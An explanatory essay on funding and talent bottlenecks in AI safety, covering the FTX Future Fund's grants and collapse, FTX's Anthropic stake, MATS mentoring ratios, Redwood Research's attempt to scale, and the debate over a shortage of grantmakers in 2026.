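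Many of these grants paid for training. The ML Safety Scholars programme received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks, or about $4,900 per student. More than 20 university students received $3,000–20,000 each for summer study and research, mostly in AI safety. Training new researchers is a sensible response to a shortage of people, but it takes years to show results.

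The open call did bring in Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell. He received $1.5 million, nearly a third of the open call's AI money, to work with his students and collaborators on the theory of AI alignment, which is about how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Levine was the sort of established outsider the fund had hoped to attract, and it singled him out as a notable case. The fund said the open call had introduced it to as many new biosecurity projects as expected, but to fewer than expected in other areas.

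Among those the fund supported, AI safety had plenty of people who could use $50,000 and few organisations that could use $5 million. This fits a funding overhang, though there are other reasons for the small grants. Biosecurity work can cost more, and a third of the biosecurity money was a single $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company preparing to test a COVID-19 vaccine in people. The fund also told regrantors that it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported, which would have excluded some of the AI safety groups best able to spend a large sum. The AI category probably understates the field's share, because the fund classed some general support separately. For example, Lightcone Infrastructure received $2 million for projects that included running LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place.

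The $20 million that the fund committed in about four months was still a lot for AI safety, equal to half of Todd's estimate for the whole field in 2019. The trial shows that a small team could quickly find people in the field who would accept money, but it provides much less evidence about whether they used it well.

### FTX's much larger investment in Anthropic

The Future Fund's AI grants were small compared with the $500 million that FTX had already invested in Anthropic. An FTX subsidiary, Clifton Bay, paid for the shares in October 2021, according to Unchained's report on a court motion in FTX's bankruptcy. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* gives the same amount and date. Anthropic did not announce the money until April 2022, as part of a $580 million funding round led by Bankman-Fried, so the investment is easy to misdate to 2022.

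FTX's investment in Anthropic was 25 times what the Future Fund had given to AI by June 2022, and nearly four times the total of the fund's grants and investments. Anthropic had about 40 staff when it announced the round, so FTX had invested about $12.5 million per employee. The company could use that much because it planned to build large-scale computing infrastructure for experiments on AI models. How much money AI safety could absorb therefore depends heavily on whether one counts companies that build AI. Anthropic called itself a safety and research company, but it also used these resources to develop commercial models, so not all of its spending was on safety.

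FTX also expected to get its money back, and it did. It received about 13.5% of Anthropic (Grigera Naón 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). Later funding rounds diluted the stake to 7.84% by January 2024. The people managing the bankruptcy sold the shares that year for $1.34 billion to help repay FTX's customers. A fund linked to Abu Dhabi's government was the biggest buyer in the first and larger sale (Blockworks, *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*). Grigera Naón put the value of the shares at about $35 billion at Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, more than twice what Todd thought the whole FTX fortune was worth in 2021.

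### The collapse and the grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team, which by then included Avital Balwit, announced their resignation the same day. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had financed the fund.

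At least one intended recipient had been more cautious. The fund had offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes data on global problems, but the organization's trustees turned the money down after making their own checks, as its founder Max Roser told Kahn.

The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report that researchers at leading universities had been left without promised grants, while others were trying to repay theirs. One doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge had to drop out, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

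Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law allows a bankrupt company to recover some of its earlier payments and share the money among its creditors. In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month. They concentrated on the largest donations. In *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly quoted a court-appointed examiner's finding that they had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. FTX's lawyers had decided that the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demands anyway. Nearly half of the Future Fund's grants up to June 2022 were that small, totalling only $2 million.

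The largest documented repayment came from Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Its *EV updates* lists the amount as $26.8 million, equal to everything the charity had received from FTX in 2022.

The recovery also affected several AI safety groups. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had received $1.25 million and decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the decision was easy because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. It set the money aside and later returned it, less its legal and administrative costs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX funds. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had received at least $6.5 million. In October 2023 FTX asked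 the court for a subpoena to obtain information about those payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

ARC's experience fits Cotton-Barratt's description of an overhang, in which a field loses few people when it loses a donor. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees left without funding. It spent $753,162 on career transitions for individual grantees and supported some organisations separately. But ARC was unusually well supported, and nobody seems to have counted how many people left AI safety because their FTX money disappeared. The people most likely to leave were those the fund had recently brought in, who had fewer other donors to turn to.

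The legal threat to most US grantees ended in November 2024, when the deadline for new claims passed. Molly's *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* notes exceptions for grantees whom FTX had already sued or who had agreed to extend the deadline. Some people still did not want to keep the money. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes a $33,000 grant with about $6,000 unspent. The author no longer had a legal duty to repay it, but concluded that stolen money should be returned to the victims or given to another good cause.

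## What limited AI safety: mentors, grantmakers and organisations

In his July 2021 update for 80,000 Hours, Todd wrote that longtermist work was short of researchers who could think of ways to spend money on a large scale, managers who could run the resulting projects, and grantmakers who could judge them. One of his examples was someone who could lead an AI research lab.

Todd typically valued an additional well-suited person in such a role at over $3 million a year in donations, and each of the research assistants, engineers and operations staff who would work under them at $400,000 to $4 million. These figures reflect Todd's own preferences, and his organisation exists to steer people into such careers.

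Todd counted about 40 junior supporting roles posted on 80,000 Hours' job board in two months, a rate of 240 a year. Perhaps 1,000 members of the movement were early in their careers and looking for that kind of work. There were therefore about four seekers for each annual opening, even though the movement complained of a shortage of people. Todd's explanation was that junior jobs exist only where someone senior has created them, and that too few experienced people had time to mentor newcomers.

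The count covered all the causes 80,000 Hours recommended most highly, and AI safety was probably worse off than average. Unlike biosecurity, it had no existing profession to hire from, so somebody had to train researchers first.

### Mentors

Much of the skill of research is choosing a question that matters and noticing early when an approach is failing. Novices mostly learn this from experienced researchers. If a researcher can supervise four novices, doubling the number of novices without finding more supervisors either halves the attention each novice gets or takes supervisors away from their own research. New supervisors come mainly from earlier novices, often after several years, and money can shorten that wait only a little.

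The best figures come from MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced ones for a few months. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes its first full-scale cohort, and its *Winter 2023* describes the next one. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* analyses applications for summer 2026, the most recent cohort with detailed figures.

| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
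|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 94 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | – | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

The 2022 applicant figure is inferred from the 33% acceptance rate that Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave in the comments on his November 2025 post, *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd also said that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022. There were only seven, so mentoring was plainly a limit that year. In 2023, MATS said it was expanding the field only as far as was prudent given the mentors and talent available. It had also added staff to supplement the mentoring by advising fellows individually on research strategy and helping them when they got stuck.

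Mentors have since become much easier to find. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows, when it expected to take 80. For winter 2026, it accepted 27% of mentor applicants. Since 2022, the number of mentors has grown about 14-fold and the number of fellows about fourfold. These counts don't measure how much time mentors give, since MATS asks for at least one hour a week with each fellow and some mentors give far more. Still, by 2024 something other than a shortage of willing mentors was limiting the programme.

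Selection was part of what limited AI safety. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 of the 2,203 applicants. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list. MATS (2026) advertised a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing for its next cohort, which lasted ten weeks. At those rates, taking all 63 would have cost about $1.9 million before housing and staff. That is small compared with the sums donors now discuss, so stipends were probably not the obstacle. MATS would also have needed more staff, more office space and more confidence in the candidates its mentors liked less. It moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 and added a track for people who want to found organisations.

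In his post, Kidd wrote that applications from mentors were growing by 50% a year, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing by only 25%. He blamed this on a lack of founders and training programmes, and acknowledged a conflict of interest because he had founded a training programme himself. He wanted the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years, but at 25% a year it would grow only sixfold.

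A commenter replied that MATS had already grown at the expense of quality, and that half the participants in recent cohorts could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd said this was wrong, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all risen. The two were partly judging different things, since a fellow can be a better engineer than the fellows of 2022 and still know less about why the work matters. The commenter also raised a version of Habryka's earlier worry about easy money, arguing that a falling acceptance rate does not prove quality because a prestigious programme attracts people who are good at getting into programmes.

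### How fast the field grew

Stephen McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had 400 full-time workers in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2025 he counted about 1,100 workers, with 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones.

The figure for technical work implies growth of 26% a year, close to Kidd's 25%. The fivefold rise in non-technical work is harder to believe. About 290 of those workers were at organisations that already existed in 2022, so part of the rise may come from counting more organisations.

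McAleese compiled the 2025 lists from web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from the organisations' websites. His technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 workers and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley told him that it had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that he was missing many academics who work on safety without calling it that. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The totals could easily be wrong by several hundred, but the technical field probably could not have grown much faster without many more people to train newcomers.

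### Redwood Research's attempt to grow quickly

Funding organisations instead of individuals lets a donor spend more with each decision. But somebody in the organisation has to choose whom to hire, divide up the work and stop failing projects. It also helps to test the research plan before hiring for it, because a change of plan can leave an organisation with the wrong staff.

Redwood Research, an AI alignment non-profit in Berkeley, made the best-documented attempt to grow quickly on money from this period. In October 2021 it had ten staff and aimed to become a lab doing a great deal of alignment work. Open Philanthropy gave it $10 million that year and another $10 million in 2022, about a third of which went on an office that Redwood ran for itself and other groups. The FTX Future Fund promised a further $6.6 million, which never arrived.

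Redwood's first big project was to train a language model never to continue a passage of text by describing an injury. The researchers searched for prompts that made the model fail and trained it on those. They fell well short of that goal, and even prompts picked at random still produced failures. They then turned to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work on it. By early 2023 they were moving away from interpretability too.

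Redwood shrank from a peak of 15 researchers, or 20 with interns, to about ten by 2023, after several rounds of layoffs and other departures. That year a group of anonymous critics called its output underwhelming given its funding. They blamed a lack of senior machine-learning researchers and said a better literature search would have shown its first project was likely to fail. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, answered that his team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts. He also thought the critics had overlooked Redwood's most important work, a method for testing explanations of how a model behaves.

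But Thomas agreed with the critics about growth. He wrote that Redwood's most important mistake had been "trying to scale up too quickly", before it had a clear idea of what research it wanted to produce, and that this had strained inexperienced managers. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had warned him about it several times. His admission is better evidence than anything the critics offered, because he still needed to raise money.

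Redwood recovered, but as a small organisation. McAleese counted ten people there in 2025, working on ways to keep an untrustworthy AI system from doing harm, and Kidd put it first in his list of successful AI safety organisations. Redwood is only one case, and people wrote about it because it had gone badly. But even with $20 million, well-connected advisers and no trouble attracting junior staff, it could not build a large lab in two years.

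### Grantmakers

Spending the money also required grantmakers. In 2023 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller longtermist grants, had the outsider's impression that Open Philanthropy employed only one person, Cotra, to make grants in technical AI safety. The manager was also unsure how hard Open Philanthropy was trying to hire, and pointed out that Karnofsky and others who could have done the job had moved to other projects. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, may therefore have been short of grantmakers partly by choice.

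The manager, who knew the Long-Term Future Fund first-hand, said it had once been short of good applications, time to assess them, or both, but by 2023 was short of money. With the same standard for grants, it could have spent $12–18 million a year, up from about $10 million earlier, because applicants had fewer other sources of funding. The fund was trying to raise money at the time.

Others in the same discussion said that the Center for AI Safety lacked the funds to hire, and that fewer than half of a recent MATS cohort had obtained grants for independent research. To applicants, a shortage of grantmakers can feel the same as a shortage of money, since an application that nobody has time to read also gets no grant. Complaints of tight funding in 2023 therefore don't show that donors had run out of money.

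In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team of AI grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organisation expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI that year. This is 25 times Todd's estimate for the whole field in 2019, and roughly $700,000 for each person working in the field by 2026, even on a high estimate of 1,400 people. Muehlhauser said that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and that when a post went unfilled, that money usually sat in an account for another year.

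Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving for another funder, estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full time. He said he had low confidence in the estimate, which had taken him 20 minutes. If these people directed $1 billion a year between them, each would be responsible for an average of $17–33 million. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs and Hazell was urging people to join his profession, so both had reasons to describe the shortage as severe.

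### Were grantmakers really scarce?

Many commenters on Muehlhauser's post did not believe him. One, who had sometimes made grants part-time for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said five groups could each use another $10 million: the research organisations Palisade, Apollo and METR; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to find such opportunities, and the commenter asked why, if that works, $50 million should wait for Coefficient Giving to recruit.

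Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

- It wants money from other donors, so as not to depend on one.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient Giving's funding bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and his staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
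- It is waiting in a queue that nobody has time to reach.

Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. The second is a decision about standards, and hiring more staff would not change it. Muehlhauser did not say how much of the unmet demand fell under each heading, which one would need to know to settle the argument.

Another commenter extended McAleese's count to about 1,400 workers in 2026 and divided it by 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker. Many of these workers are employed by AI companies or governments and need no grants. If a typical organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would handle about three organisations, and some of the grants would be simple renewals.

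A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work in the field if funded. The commenter objected that almost anyone could belong to that group. That is fair, but the ratio of 28 is also a poor measure, because it is based only on people already in the field, and much of a grantmaker's job is to bring in others.

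Muehlhauser said he wanted more staff mainly for active grantmaking, which takes far more time per dollar spent than judging applications. Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls to make time for this work, and the Future Fund had barely begun it by June 2022.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the effort works. Muehlhauser reported strong success, and Hazell said that many of the best results were too sensitive to publish. A favourite public example is MATS, which received $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a side project of some people at Stanford. But those people had already thought of the project, so the example is better evidence for funding small groups early than for recruiting founders for a funder's own ideas. One sceptical commenter thought that field-building was usually so hard that grantmakers without good applications should consider doing direct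 work themselves.

The hiring round is the strongest evidence against a simple shortage of people. Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because it had too few applications. It then received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that an applicant posted, for a set of jobs that included work on other catastrophic risks. Muehlhauser said rounds often ended with fewer hires than planned because too few candidates met the standard. Commenters told him to lower the standard or hire more managers.

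He had some reason not to. A bad grantmaker with $30 million can do damage, for instance by paying an organisation to grow before it is ready. He also said that generalists straight out of university had done well on his team, but that he could hire only so many before he needed experienced people to manage them. Redwood had run into the same limit, and so had Todd's thousand job-seekers in 2021. People who could manage junior grantmakers could often also lead a research group or supervise fellows at MATS, so filling one of these roles tends to make another harder to fill.

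A high standard makes sense only if the money will do more good later, and Muehlhauser noted that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to take over AI research within a year or two. If they are right, money held back for a year may miss the period when it matters most. On that view, hiring a somewhat weaker grantmaker would be better than leaving $30 million unspent, and funders should approve some spending that falls below today's standard. One commenter had the impression that funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

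Much of the shortage in 2026 comes from the funder's standards, and the truly scarce people are experienced managers. In 2022, by contrast, MATS could find only seven mentors, and a lower funding bar would not have produced more. Open Philanthropy's small technical staff was also a limit. It could have done more to hire grantmakers, but they would still have had very few organisations able to grow to choose from.
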